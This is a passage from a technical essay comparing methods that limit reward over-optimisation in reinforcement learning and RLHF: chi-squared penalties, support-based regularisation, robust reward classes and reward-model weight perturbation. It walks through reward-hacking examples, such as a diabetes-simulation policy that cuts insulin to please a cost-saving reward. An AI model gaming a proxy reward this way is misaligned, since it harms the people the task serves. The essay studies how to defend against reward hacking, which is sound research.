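KL penalties usually compare the trained policy's choices with the reference policy's one step at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulation of patients with diabetes, where the policy trains on a hand-written reward that favours saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's choices, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

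They therefore compare how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action. If these frequencies are μ and μ_ref, the penalty is based on the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ μ² / μ_ref − 1.

The χ² divergence belongs to the same invariant family as KL but penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. It is about 1, 1 and 100 for the three rows of the table above.

Their main theorem covers learned rewards as well as hand-written ones. Suppose the learned and true rewards have correlation ρ over what the reference policy does, and the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

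true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) · [learned improvement − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)],

with both improvements in standard deviations under the reference policy. If ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the theorem guarantees a true improvement once the learned reward has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² = 100, it takes 6.

In the diabetes simulation, the reference policy's true score was −73 thousand. Training without a penalty lowered it to −599 thousand. With a chi-squared penalty, the score was −75 thousand when the penalty applied to choices and −48 thousand when it applied to visited states and actions. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, these two penalties are the same. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL in that setting, but by less than the variation between the KL runs. All these results use the penalty strength that scored best for each method on the true reward, which a developer would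 not know.

Estimating how often policies visit each state can also reintroduce a metric. Exact glucose readings rarely repeat, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits a state than the reference policy does. Such a network tends to give similar readings similar estimates, so the format and units of its inputs affect which states it scores like those the reference policy often visits.

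### Staying where the reward model has data

A reference policy is only a rough guide to where the reward model is accurate. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward model's training data instead. Its reward model also learns to predict the next token in the answers it was trained on. If the model gives a token zero probability at some point in an answer, the method assigns that token the lowest possible value there. It leaves the values of other tokens unchanged.

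In tests, a larger model stood in for human judges. The reward model agreed with it on 76 percent of comparisons when the policy's answers contained only supported tokens, but on 58 percent when they contained unsupported ones. This method let policies move further from their starting point than a KL penalty did before their true scores fell.

Someone has to set a cutoff for "no chance", because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. The method also can't correct errors the reward model learned from its training data, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. The answer "Take 50 mg with food" could consist entirely of supported tokens and still recommend a dangerous dose.

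### Preparing for many possible rewards

Another approach is to specify a class of rewards, any of which might be the true one. The simplest class contains every reward that differs from the learned one by at most ε in any state. The essay *Bounding Goodhart's Law* shows that the best policy for the learned reward then earns at most 2ε less true reward than the best possible policy. This needs no metric, but someone has to establish ε for states without labels, which was the purpose of the Lipschitz bounds. A reader commented on the essay that such uniform limits are very unrealistic, because errors are probably very large in a few cases.

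In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use a broader class, which contains every reward that has a given correlation with the learned one over the reference policy's behavior. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward in the class. If the given correlation is positive, the class can't contain both a reward and its reversal, whereas a Lipschitz constraint permits both. But they know of no principled way to choose the correlation, and they chose values from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the task. The class also allows arbitrarily low rewards for states that the reference policy never visits.

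They also tried a narrower class of rewards, limited to weighted sums of known features with no negative weights. To define it, someone has to list the features and decide which direction is good for each. The worst-case weights show where the policy is most vulnerable. In a pandemic simulation, the list covered infections and the severity of restrictions but omitted political cost, which was part of the true reward. The method's advantage shrank when the researchers tested it on rewards that included features missing from its list. They didn't try it on the diabetes task, because choosing features there would have required knowing what clinicians wanted.

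### Perturbing the reward model's weights

Gradient regularisation, an alternative to the KL penalty, is based on small changes to the policy's weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) considers small changes to the reward model's weights instead. In the training method it uses, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and an answer's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error that flips the sign of A pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

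They calculate how far the weights of the reward model's final layer would have to move, in straight-line distance, to flip the sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

Let h be an answer's internal vector and h̄ the group's average vector. Training multiplies the answer's influence by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error to guard against. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but h is at distance 2 from h̄ for one and at distance 10 for the other. Dividing advantage by distance gives a Δ of 0.25 for the closer answer and 0.05 for the more distant one. With ε = 0.1, the closer answer keeps 60 percent of its influence, while the other's influence is reversed because its multiplier is −1.

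The method was meant to measure changes in weights, but its formula still divides by a distance between answers. That distance depends on arbitrary scales, as with the film vectors that Steck and colleagues studied. Suppose the final layer's weights are 1 and 0.5, and two answers differ from the average by (1, 0) and (0, 2). Both have an advantage of 1, but Δ is 1 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second. Multiplying the first coordinate of every vector by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 changes no reward, but it lowers the first answer's Δ to 0.1, making that answer the less trusted of the two. Ono and colleagues describe an alternative that measures changes in the weights by how tightly the training comparisons constrain them. This would largely remove the problem, but it requires the reward model's training data, which their method is designed not to need.

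Ono and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of model and task, again with a stronger model as the judge, and it did best in five. For the smallest model, it raised the share of summaries that beat human-written ones from 21 to 60 percent. In the sixth, a summarisation test, the support-based method of Dai and colleagues did better, by 78 percent to 66. In another, with a larger model, the support-based method scored 63 percent, against 90 percent with no extra safeguard. Ono and colleagues still needed a KL penalty, because true scores collapsed when the penalty was very weak.

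### What outsiders could inspect and contest

Laidlaw and colleagues write that constraining a policy's behaviour "simply shifts the difficulty" of designing a reward to specifying the constraints. This objection closely resembles the relocation claim, and it applies in part to every safeguard in this section, including their own. The choices these safeguards require differ in how easily people outside the company could examine and dispute them.

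| What someone chooses | What an outsider could object to | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| A metric | Two answers that are too close or too far apart | Hiding a real difference in value |
| A reference policy | An answer it gives too often or too rarely | Preserving bad habits and discouraging rare good answers |
| Training data that defines support | A kind of answer missing from the data | Trusting errors in familiar wording |
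| A class of rewards | A missing feature or an optimistic correlation | Leaving out something people value |
| A set of changes to the weights | Little, because the weights have no agreed meaning | Trusting an error that small changes don't reveal |

A list of features, or a metric that gives each feature a weight, is probably the easiest to contest, since a patients' group could see at once that comfort is missing. A reference policy is easy to try out, because anyone with access can ask it questions, but its probabilities are hard to interpret. If each of ten tokens in a paraphrase is half as likely as its counterpart in the original, the paraphrase is about a thousand times less likely, even if nobody thinks it is worse. As with an embedding, retraining the reference policy to settle one complaint would also affect other answers.

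These safeguards fail in different ways, which is a reason to combine them. A bad metric can force a safe answer and a dangerous one to have nearly the same reward, which a KL penalty never does. A KL penalty is weakest against rare answers with extreme scores, and a smoothness limit can constrain those scores if labelled answers are nearby. Using both requires someone to choose a metric and a reference policy. Neither would do much about a reward model that overrates long answers in general if the reference policy already produces many of them.
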